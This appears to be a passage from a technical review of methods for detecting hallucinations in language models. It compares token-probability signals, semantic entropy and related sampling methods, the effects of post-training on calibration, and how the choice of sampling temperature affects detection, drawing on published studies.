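| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

For each signal, the last two columns use the threshold that best balances them. For CCP, that threshold flags everything. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. This weighting fails on names like "Santa Cruz", because removing either word changes the sentence very little. The Focus method scores only names and other keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them.

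Some of Focus's lead probably comes from the test's setup. Yeh and colleagues label neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so a signal that ignores them gets many easy units right. The CCP formula they give also lacks the exemption for function words that raised AUROC by 0.03 in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. Even with these advantages, more than 60% of the units Focus flags are correct.

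Position in the sentence explains part of the difficulty. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. But token probabilities are lowest at the start, where many continuations are possible, and rise as the sentence goes on. Lists also cause false alarms. *HalluEntity*, the journal version of the paper, gives the example of an actress's films. Several titles could correctly come first, so each gets a low probability even though all of them are right.

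All these scores are hard to interpret because ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while the probabilities come from 17 other models reading its text. A model may give a true statement a low probability only because it would have worded the statement differently. Fadeeva and colleagues had already rejected this design for that reason, and CCP did better when they tested it on each model's own writing. HalluEntity is therefore better evidence about where errors occur in a text than about how well a model's own probabilities reveal them.

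### The shape of entropy along an answer

A brief spike in entropy can be a better sign of an unreliable answer than the average entropy. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) first scored answers by their average token entropy, which gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 on trivia questions for four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They then trained a small classifier on labelled answers. For each candidate token rank, from most likely to fifteenth, the classifier uses the average and highest contributions to entropy across the answer. This raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

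On a different set of questions, the same classifier scored only 0.65 to 0.73, but still beat the plain average for every model. Moslonka and colleagues also found false alarms caused by phrasing, especially near the start of an answer, which fits the pattern in HalluEntity.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that the whole distribution of token entropies differs between right and wrong answers. They compared the two in 80 combinations of model and dataset. Even after they removed the difference in averages, the distributions differed significantly in all 80. Their score combines the average with the peak:

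score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

F(h) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is at most h. The formula is easy to use but improves very little on perplexity. On Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was within about 0.02 of perplexity's on all eight datasets, and less than 0.01 higher on average. Villani and colleagues also built the reference set from the same answers they tested. A difference between thousands of pooled tokens can be statistically significant and still barely help to sort individual answers. The score is also weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which would include the one about the bridge.

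*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures entropy after each step of a model's written reasoning. The model completes the solution five times from that step, and the entropy is that of the five final answers, not of the tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, chains of reasoning in which entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the others. On MATH-500, a harder set, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, but only 27% of the chains were in the first group.

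In a pilot with 300 problems, the total drop in entropy did not predict whether an answer was correct, because some chains quickly settled on a wrong one. Keeping only the chains whose entropy fell steadily raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8%. Zhao acknowledges that sampling three or five complete solutions and measuring their agreement can do slightly better when the system answers the same share of problems. But the trajectory method needs only about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth of the number needed to sample 40 full chains.

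Zhao also reports that confidence from token probabilities becomes worse calibrated as reasoning proceeds, with the calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the conversion from probabilities to confidence gave every problem a value between 0.80 and 0.82 at the first step, and the average barely changed later. The error at the eighth step therefore mostly reflects how often the model solved the problems that took eight steps, which are likely to be harder.

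### What post-training does to calibration

A base model has been through pretraining only. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, through example answers and rewards for preferred or correct ones, but also tends to make its token probabilities too high. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, their counts give the following shares of wrong answers.

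| Model | Wrong among confident answers: base | Post-trained | ECE: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training. Part of that increase arises because post-trained models give far more answers, right and wrong, a confidence above 0.95. The share of these answers that were wrong rose about three- to tenfold. That is still serious for a developer who treats 0.95 as nearly certain, since about a quarter of such answers were wrong for three of the five models.

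The prompt format accounts for some of the effect. Three post-trained models made fewer confident errors with the bare prompts given to their base versions than with their usual chat format, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base versions made. A wordier answer may itself raise the geometric mean, as the padded bridge answer did.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same deterioration after every stage of post-training in Olmo2, an open model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Its proposed fix is to take the answer from the post-trained model and the probabilities from the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the ECE on trivia questions from 0.17 to 0.03 without any labelled answers. On a set of real Google queries, it cut the ECE only from 0.45 to 0.25, while rescaling the model's scores with a single number fitted to labelled answers cut it to 0.05.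 Ordinary recalibration is therefore the better first choice for a developer who has labelled answers. The *BaseCal* method also requires access to the base model, which rules it out for most commercial systems.

Further training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning. This does not contradict the Olmo2 result, because the fine-tuning data covered the same tasks as the test and included exercises in judging answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the usual deterioration to incentives, since developers train for accuracy and rarely measure calibration. That is plausible, and close to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of guessing, but these comparisons of models before and after training can't establish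 it.

### Which APIs return token probabilities

OpenAI's API reference lists token log-probabilities as an optional output for the model's messages. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so −0.51 corresponds to 0.60. Moslonka and colleagues give a maximum of 20 candidates per token, and a user in the developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that a request for 20 works with GPT-4.1 nano. Support for one model doesn't guarantee support for another, even from the same provider, so a developer should send a test request to the model the system will use.

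Twenty candidate tokens are enough for the methods above. CCP stopped improving at about eight candidates, and the classifier by Moslonka and colleagues stopped improving at eight to ten. Moslonka and colleagues found that, for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the candidates beyond the top ten together usually had less than 0.01% of the probability. They note that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, typically return probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever sampling temperature the developer sets.

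Token probabilities reveal less about confidence when a model's reasoning is hidden. OpenAI's list of optional outputs includes log-probabilities for the visible message but only an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens. The developer can measure how probable "1931" was once the model had finished reasoning, but not whether the reasoning switched between 1931 and 1913. A high probability in the final message may only mean that the model is repeating a year it chose while reasoning.

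## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

A developer who can't see a model's reasoning can still have it work through the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, using only their text. If the model is uncertain which of two years is correct, some answers will give one and some the other. This method requires generating several answers to every question, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake each time.

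### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is the best-known signal of this kind. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal made it a standard method for detecting hallucinations.

The system begins by sampling several answers, usually five or ten, at a temperature near 1. An entailment model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each supports the other. "It opened in the early 1930s" therefore goes in a separate group from "It opened in 1931", because the support runs only one way. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

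semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. In the bridge example, the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from affecting the entropy. Suppose three of the six answers that give 1931 begin with "The bridge" and the other three with "It". Counting each wording separately would give the ten answers shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.31, even though the distribution of years is unchanged.

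If token probabilities are available, pₖ can instead be the total probability of the distinct answers in a group, divided by the total for all groups. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that this division discards information. In their example, five sampled answers cover 80% of the model's probability in one case and 40% in another, but semantic entropy is the same because the proportions between the groups are. Their alternative treats the probability the samples don't cover as ignorance, which gives 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second.

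An entailment model's judgements are not always consistent. It may match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, so a group can contain answers that do not match each other.

### Scoring one answer and allowing partial agreement

Like token entropy, semantic entropy does not depend on which answer the user sees. It stays at 0.90 even if the system displays "1928", which nine of the ten samples contradict. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, scores the displayed answer one sentence at a time. In its entailment version, an entailment model takes each sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and the score is the average probability of contradiction across the samples. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, "It opened in 1931" scores 0.4 and "It opened in 1928" scores 0.9.

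*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the formula, which ignores the neutral probability and rescales the probabilities of support and contradiction to add up to 1. This can mislead when a sample doesn't mention the fact. If the entailment model gives a 1% probability to support, 3% to contradiction and 96% to neutral, the rescaled probability of contradiction is 75%.

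Other methods measure how much answers agree instead of sorting them into groups. They treat the sampled answers as points in a graph and give the connection between each pair a weight from 0 to 1, which is the average probability that each answer entails the other. Wang and Zhang describe several ways to turn such a graph into a score. The degree score is 1 minus the average weight over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. The eigenvalue score estimates the number of distinct meanings from the graph's structure. Kernel language entropy spreads similarity along the connections, which raises the similarity between answers that share neighbours, and then computes the entropy of the resulting matrix.

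| Signal | Score on the bridge question |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.40 if the system displays 1931; 0.90 if it displays 1928 |
| Degree score | 0.54 |
| Eigenvalue score | 3 |
| Kernel language entropy, with strong smoothing | 0.90 |

These values assume that every pair of answers either matches perfectly or contradicts completely. The methods differ more when answers overlap. If the single 1928 answer had been "the early 1930s", semantic entropy would stay at 0.90, because the answer would still form its own group. But it would connect to each of the six 1931 answers with a strength of 0.5, which would lower the degree score from 0.54 to 0.48.

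### Rephrasing the question

A model may repeat a mistake because of how the user worded the question. To test for this, a system can give the model rephrased versions of the question and compare the answers. One such method, SPUQ, measures how similar the original answer is to each new one, and gives more weight to rewordings that stay close to the original question.

In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested rephrasing and better grouping separately. They wrote three paraphrases of each question, sampled eight answers to each, and tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on three question sets. The results for rephrasing were less favourable than the modest gains the paper describes. With the usual grouping by entailment, rephrasing raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in three of the six combinations of model and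 question set and lowered it in the other three, with an average loss of about 0.01. With the improved grouping, rephrasing raised AUROC by about 0.02 on average, and nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3-14B on questions without a supporting passage.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Two long answers rarely support each other completely, because each contains details that the other lacks. Comparing ten whole biographies would probably produce ten groups, so nearly every question would get the maximum entropy. Developers therefore compare long answers by sentence or by individual claim.

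SelfCheckGPT works on sentences. LUQ, a method for long texts, measures how much the other sampled answers support each sentence, and one version first splits the text into individual facts. Another method extracts the claims from all the sampled answers, merges duplicates and links each claim to every answer that supports it. It rates a claim as more credible when short paths through these links connect it to the other claims and answers.

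Suppose a model writes ten short histories of the bridge. All ten say that it crosses a river, six say that it opened in 1931, and one names the engineer. A single score for the whole text would hide these differences, but with a score for each claim, a reviewer can see that the date and the engineer need checking. However, the nine histories that leave out the engineer don't contradict the one that names him. Any score based on how often a claim appears will be low for true details that the model seldom mentions.

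### How many samples to draw

With too few samples, a model can look certain by chance, because semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree. If the model gives the three years with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that all samples agree is 24% with three samples, 8% with five and 0.6% with ten.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with the number of samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, found a less regular pattern using 3 to 20 samples. Ten samples gave the best average over six sets of text questions, but the best number varied from set to set.

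Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Ten samples need about ten times as many output tokens as one, including any hidden reasoning, although the system can generate them in parallel. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 runs of the entailment model, compared with 20 for five answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues calculate that the computation grows with the square of the number of samples for semantic entropy and with the cube for kernel language entropy. This matters little at ten samples because entailment models are small.

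Adaptive sampling saves money by drawing more answers only when the early ones disagree. Suppose a system draws three answers, stops if they agree, and otherwise continues to ten. Suppose the model gives the same answer 98% of the time on 80% of questions, and the other 20% are like the bridge question. The system would draw about 4.4 answers per question instead of ten. But it would stop early and report no uncertainty on 24% of the bridge-like questions, compared with 0.6% if it always drew ten. Starting with five answers would reduce the 24% to 8% but raise the average to about 6.3 answers per question.

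### How the sampling methods compare

In the broadest recent comparison, Wang and Zhang tested 11 sampling methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They gave each model 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, a set of conversations about passages. For most methods, they drew five samples per question at a temperature of 1. The methods based on rephrasing used the original question and four rewordings instead. Each method had to predict whether a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, was correct. GPT-5.1 labelled these answers as correct or incorrect.

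All 11 methods had an average AUROC between 0.756 and 0.783. The table shows eight of them, with the average over the three sets for GPT-5-mini in the last column.

| Signal | AUROC, all models | AUROC, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| Degree score | 0.782 | 0.746 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 | 0.744 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.776 | 0.746 |
| SPUQ (rephrased questions) | 0.776 | 0.769 |
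| Average embedding similarity | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| Inverse-entropy (rephrased questions) | 0.756 | 0.758 |

Wang and Zhang conclude that entailment models compare answers better than embeddings do, because two answers can have similar embeddings and still disagree on a date or a name. The results of the top three methods fit that explanation, but semantic entropy also uses an entailment model and scored slightly lower than the method that averages embedding similarity. The leading methods may do better as much because they measure degrees of agreement as because they use entailment.

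On GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the four models, semantic entropy ranked last of the 11 methods and the two methods based on rephrasing ranked first. This may be because stronger models tend to repeat a mistake until the question is reworded. But DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't show the same pattern, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini got only about 25 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong, so any one method's AUROC on that set has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

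### When every sample has the same meaning

Pawar and colleagues found that semantic entropy can fail badly. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) on seven tasks, including finance questions, ambiguous questions, summaries of financial texts and reading amounts from handwritten cheques. They normally drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, and 20 for the cheques.

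The share of hallucinated answers for which all samples fell into one group ranged from 39% for the ambiguous questions to 99% for the financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, just as it is when the model repeats a correct answer every time. On GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the seven tasks, so on several of them it did no better than guessing.

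Drawing more samples helps only slowly. If a model gives the same wrong year 95% of the time, ten samples all agree in 60% of cases, and a 90% chance of seeing any other answer requires 45 samples. Statistical corrections for unseen answers don't solve the problem either. Pawar and colleagues tested one that estimates the true number of meanings from how many appeared only once. For the bridge question, it raises the estimate from 3 to 3.3. When all ten samples share one meaning, no meaning has appeared only once, so the estimate stays at 1.

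The way Pawar and colleagues grouped answers may explain part of this failure. They computed an embedding of each answer, instead of using an entailment model, and put two answers in the same group if their cosine similarity reached a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, and the threshold was between 0.80 and 0.95, chosen separately for each task. "It opened in 1931" and "It opened in 1913" could easily end up in the same group this way, whereas a good entailment model would separate them.

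Some of their own results suggest that the grouping hid real disagreement between the samples. A graded score, which uses the same similarities without a threshold, had an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, while semantic entropy scored about 0.5 on both. But the graded score reached only 0.47 and 0.58 on the same two tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, and about 0.54 on GPT-5.4's answers to the finance questions.

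Tong and colleagues tested the effect of grouping more cleanly, because they changed how answers were grouped but kept semantic entropy as the measure. On questions about a supplied passage, grouping by entailment alone gave an AUROC of 0.61 for Llama 3 8B and 0.53 for Qwen3-14B. Combining exact matching, embeddings and entailment raised these to 0.73 and 0.71. Given the low scores for entailment alone, Pawar and colleagues would not necessarily have got good results by replacing embeddings with an entailment model.

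The 99% figure for financial summaries probably reflects the unit of comparison more than the model. Summaries of the same text are very similar, and one wrong number barely changes a paragraph's embedding. An entailment model would probably make the opposite mistake and put nearly every summary in its own group. Neither approach can find the wrong number without splitting the summaries into claims.

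For short factual answers, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from grouping and how much from models repeating their errors. Regrouping Pawar and colleagues' samples with an entailment model would answer this. Until someone does, their results are strong evidence against semantic entropy with embedding groups and weaker evidence against the version in *Nature*. The tests were also small, with at most 200 questions per task and only 30 in one task.

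### Confident errors on facts the model knows

There is also evidence, not based on embeddings, that models repeat errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model can answer correctly but gets wrong, with high certainty, in a slightly different context. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly both when it chose the most likely token at each step and in five further samples. They then added an introduction before the same question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered wrongly.

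For each model, they set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from these errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it, whether they measured certainty by the first token's probability, the margin between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. Of three uncertainty measures they used to filter out errors, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers missed the most.

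An imperfect signal will put some errors on the wrong side of any threshold, so these percentages alone don't establish a separate kind of error. The overlap between contexts is stronger evidence. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the child's introduction with those under a story about two students taking a test. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, 17% of the confident errors found in either context occurred in both, compared with about 3% for random selections of errors. The same questions therefore produce confident errors in both contexts more often than chance would predict.

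The prompts were chosen because they cause errors, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages don't estimate how often current systems fail in ordinary use. These models gave the right answer when asked directly, so sampling answers to the plain question as well would reveal the disagreement. The same method should detect Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions", which some rewording corrects. Rewording may not expose an error if the model never learned the right answer.

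### Comparing different models

If one model always gives the same wrong year, a second model may give a different one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect this in *HACK*. They sorted the errors of Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by whether the model encoded the right answer and whether it gave the wrong one with high certainty. The models made different errors even on facts that all three encoded. According to Wang and Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that comparing a model's answers only with each other may already work nearly as well as it can, and that even a weaker second model adds useful information.

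A second model also makes mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with perfect agreement between its samples, and 900 of the answers are right. A second model disagrees with 60 of the 100 wrong answers, but also with 90 of the right ones. Flagging every disagreement would catch 60 errors that resampling could not detect, but 90 of the 150 flags would be false alarms. A weaker second model would probably cause more false alarms, so a second model is more useful if it is accurate on the same subject and makes different mistakes from the first.

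Having several copies of one model discuss a question is a poor substitute, because the copies share the same training. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which copies take different roles, propose answers and then deliberate. Its average AUROC was 0.787, barely above SelfCheckGPT's 0.783. Wang and Zhang suggest that copies in the minority sometimes adopted the majority's wrong answer.

Different models can share mistakes too, since developers train them on much of the same public text. If several models repeat a widely copied mistake, their agreement makes it look more reliable. Pawar and colleagues caution that comparing models may add little when answers with the same wrong meaning keep recurring.

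## Choosing the sampling temperature

How often sampled answers agree depends partly on the sampling temperature. Developers usually set one temperature for every question, so the setting doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right. But it changes the signals computed from the samples, and a poor choice can hide real uncertainty or create disagreement on questions the model can answer reliably.

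### How temperature changes the signals

The table shows the probabilities of the three bridge years at four temperatures, with their entropy in nats. The last column gives the entropy for a well-known fact whose three candidate answers have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 at T = 1.

| Temperature | 1931 | 1913 | 1928 | Entropy, bridge | Entropy, well-known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
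| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.57 |

The model's scores for the years are the same in every row, so its knowledge is unchanged. At a temperature of 0.1, ten sampled answers about the bridge would all agree 99% of the time, so a system could not distinguish the guess from the well-known fact. At a temperature of 2, answers about the well-known fact have almost the same entropy as answers about the bridge at 0.5. An entropy threshold therefore works only at the temperature the developer chose it for. For example, a system that flags entropies above 0.8 would flag the bridge answer at T = 1 and miss it at T = 0.5.

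Very high temperatures are worse than the table suggests, because a real model chooses from its whole vocabulary, not just three years. As the temperature rises, all tokens approach the same probability. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the maximum entropy is 17 bits per token under the formula given by Moslonka and colleagues, and text sampled at that level would be gibberish.

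APIs usually return token probabilities at T = 1, whatever the sampling temperature, because common systems calculate them from the raw scores before dividing by the temperature. This keeps token-based signals comparable between settings, but a calculation can end up combining samples drawn at one temperature with probabilities from another. Suppose ten samples drawn at T = 0.5 give 1931 eight times and 1913 twice, and the returned probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Semantic entropy is 0.50 if the system counts the answers, but 0.64 if it weights them by the returned probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

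### Repeatable errors at low temperature

A low temperature makes the model's preferred answer repeatable, whether or not that answer is true. At a temperature of 0, the system always picks the most likely token, so it always says the bridge opened in 1931. If that year is correct, the system is right every time, compared with six times out of ten when sampling at T = 1. If the bridge opened in 1913, the system is never right, compared with three times out of ten at T = 1.

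In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make GPT-5 more consistent on industrial tasks such as diagnosing faults in heating systems. They rejected a lower temperature as a remedy for hallucination because it cannot correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. They did not test this, but other researchers have since measured the effect.

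Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (*One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, 2026) gave four open models problems in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every problem, as the temperature rose from 0, the chance of a correct answer either fell from 1 or rose from 0 to a peak and then fell. In a common version of the second pattern, the peak came at a temperature just above 0 and the problem was fairly easy. The model could solve such a problem, but choosing the most likely token at each step led it to a wrong answer, which a little randomness was enough to avoid.

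Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. As the blog zansara explains, the model then always picks the token with the highest score, but the computed scores can vary slightly between runs. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Developers should not treat this occasional variation as a measure of uncertainty.

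### Whether higher temperatures cause more errors

Raising the temperature moves probability from the model's preferred answer to its alternatives. The preferred answer is right more often than any one alternative, so average accuracy should fall, even though it rises on some questions. The curves measured by Orly and colleagues are consistent with this, since accuracy eventually declined towards zero regardless of the starting point.

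According to *Control the Temperature*, accuracy on tasks such as mathematical reasoning falls at high temperatures because the system samples wrong continuations at a few sensitive positions in the text. Replacing "therefore" with a synonym does no harm, but a wrong digit can make every later step wrong. In a long answer, even a small rise in this risk matters. If each of 200 tokens independently had a 0.1% chance of starting a wrong continuation, 18% of answers would contain at least one. At 0.3%, the share would be 45%. The paper proposes estimating the risk at each position, taking the most likely token where the risk is high, and sampling at a high temperature elsewhere.

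A higher error rate can be acceptable when there is a way to pick out the right answer. For example, programmers can generate many versions of a program and keep one that passes its tests. Orly and colleagues studied this situation, counting a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct. They found that higher temperatures worked better for some hard problems, but this doesn't justify showing a single high-temperature answer to a factual question, where no such test is available.

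### Whether higher temperatures make errors easier to detect

A system can use one temperature for the answer it displays and another for the samples used to check it, as Wang and Zhang did. Raising only the samples' temperature adds no errors to the displayed answer, so that temperature can be chosen solely to improve the uncertainty signal.

Raising the temperature somewhat from very low values clearly helps detect unreliable answers by sampling, because identical samples carry no information about disagreement. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reports that this kind of detection became harder when its researchers lowered the temperature to 0.5, and they did not expect it to work at all at very low temperatures.

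In the range that developers commonly use, the differences are smaller. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, with ten samples per question. When the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.84 to 0.87 and that of the degree score from 0.85 to 0.87, while that of semantic entropy stayed at 0.82. The pattern was less regular after fine-tuning on similar questions. In one fine-tuned version, the degree score's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.87 over the same range.

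*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that temperatures between 0.7 and 1 worked best, in this case for models that reason before deciding whether content breaks a rule. The probability of the final label is often close to 0 or 1 in such models, which makes it a poor measure of confidence. Repeating the reasoning and averaging the results moved some of these extreme values towards the middle. At temperatures up to 1, more repetitions kept improving performance, though by less each time.

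Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and measured the average AUROC of three classifiers, each trained on a combination of token probabilities and differences in meaning between samples. Changing the temperature had opposite effects on this average for two sets of questions.

| Question set | AUROC at 0.5 | AUROC at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
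| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, so the classifiers had more disagreement to use as a signal. More variety may be harmful on AmbigQA because its questions can have several correct answers. One asks how many people sit on a criminal jury, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction. A higher temperature will produce more of these correct alternatives, which a classifier can mistake for signs of guessing.

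That explanation is plausible, but the measurements are too noisy to confirm it. With about 200 questions in each set, AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so the rise on HotpotQA could be due to chance. Part of the larger fall on AmbigQA may also be noise. When Pawar and colleagues generated GPT-4.1-mini's answers again at the default temperature of 1, the average AUROC of the same kind of classifiers on AmbigQA changed from about 0.55 to 0.46. Their results are a good reason to test the temperature on the intended task rather than choose 0.5 for every ambiguous question.

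Zhao's tests on mathematics problems show a similarly irregular pattern. Chains of reasoning with steadily falling entropy were more accurate than the others by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. Zhao suggests that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add unrelated noise. However, the largest gap came at the lowest temperature, and with 300 problems per setting, each gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

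The evidence is different when the displayed answer itself is sampled at a higher temperature. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They generated answers to trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B at several temperatures. Higher temperatures typically produce more hallucinations, so they used 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers at each temperature to keep the comparison fair. Every classifier they tested detected errors better as the temperature rose.

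Even so, users may not see fewer undetected errors. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may differ in kind, and some of the additional errors may be unlucky draws that are easy to spot. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers per 1,000 at a low temperature and a detector catches 60% of them. If a higher temperature produces 400 wrong answers and the detector catches 70%, users still see 120 undetected errors, and the system has to handle 100 more flagged answers. A low temperature is therefore usually safer for the displayed answer.

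### Drawing samples at several temperatures

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) found that the best temperature for detecting unreliable answers changed with both the model and the questions. For semantic entropy on the open model Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 for trivia and 0.3 for mathematics. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1 on the same trivia questions. Finding the best value requires labelled answers and a new search for each combination of model and question set.

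Their alternative avoids the search by using a different temperature for each sample. In their tests, the system drew five answers to each question, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1, and then computed semantic entropy or another signal in the usual way. They judged whether the model was right using a separate answer generated at 0.1.

Cecere and colleagues tested four open models on four sets of up to 1,000 questions each. They measured how far each approach fell short of the best fixed temperature, which they identified from the same test results. The average shortfall was 3.77% for Monte Carlo Temperature, 5.34% for a fixed temperature that had worked well on other models and questions, and 5.85% for a fixed temperature chosen at random. Monte Carlo Temperature beat the fixed temperature taken from other models and questions in 63% of cases and the random one in 72%.

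The practical gain is small. If the best temperature gives an AUROC of 0.80, these shortfalls correspond to about 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Low-temperature samples also add little information about a question like the one about the bridge, because all five would agree 27% of the time, compared with 8% at T = 1. Monte Carlo Temperature, which requires no additional samples, is therefore most useful to a developer who has no labelled answers and no good reason to prefer a particular temperature.

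Orly and colleagues found a similar result when they counted solved problems instead of detecting errors. Spreading the attempts evenly over a range of temperatures did only slightly worse than using a carefully tuned single temperature, because some attempts always fell in a useful range.

The temperature can also vary within an answer. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept a temperature of 0.8 for the words likely to carry the answer and lowered it for the rest. The samples then shared more of their wording, so the system could reuse earlier calculations. Across two models and four sets of questions, this made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast, while the average AUROC of seven detection methods changed by −0.005 to +0.013. Variation in the surrounding words seems to contribute little to detection. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which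 limits it to open-weight models.

### Setting the temperature through an API

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any sampling temperature. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether users can change the temperature, and the rules can differ between its models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, accepted only the default temperature of 1. Where the temperature is fixed, a developer can still measure agreement between samples but can't use Monte Carlo Temperature or generate the displayed answer at a lower temperature than the samples.

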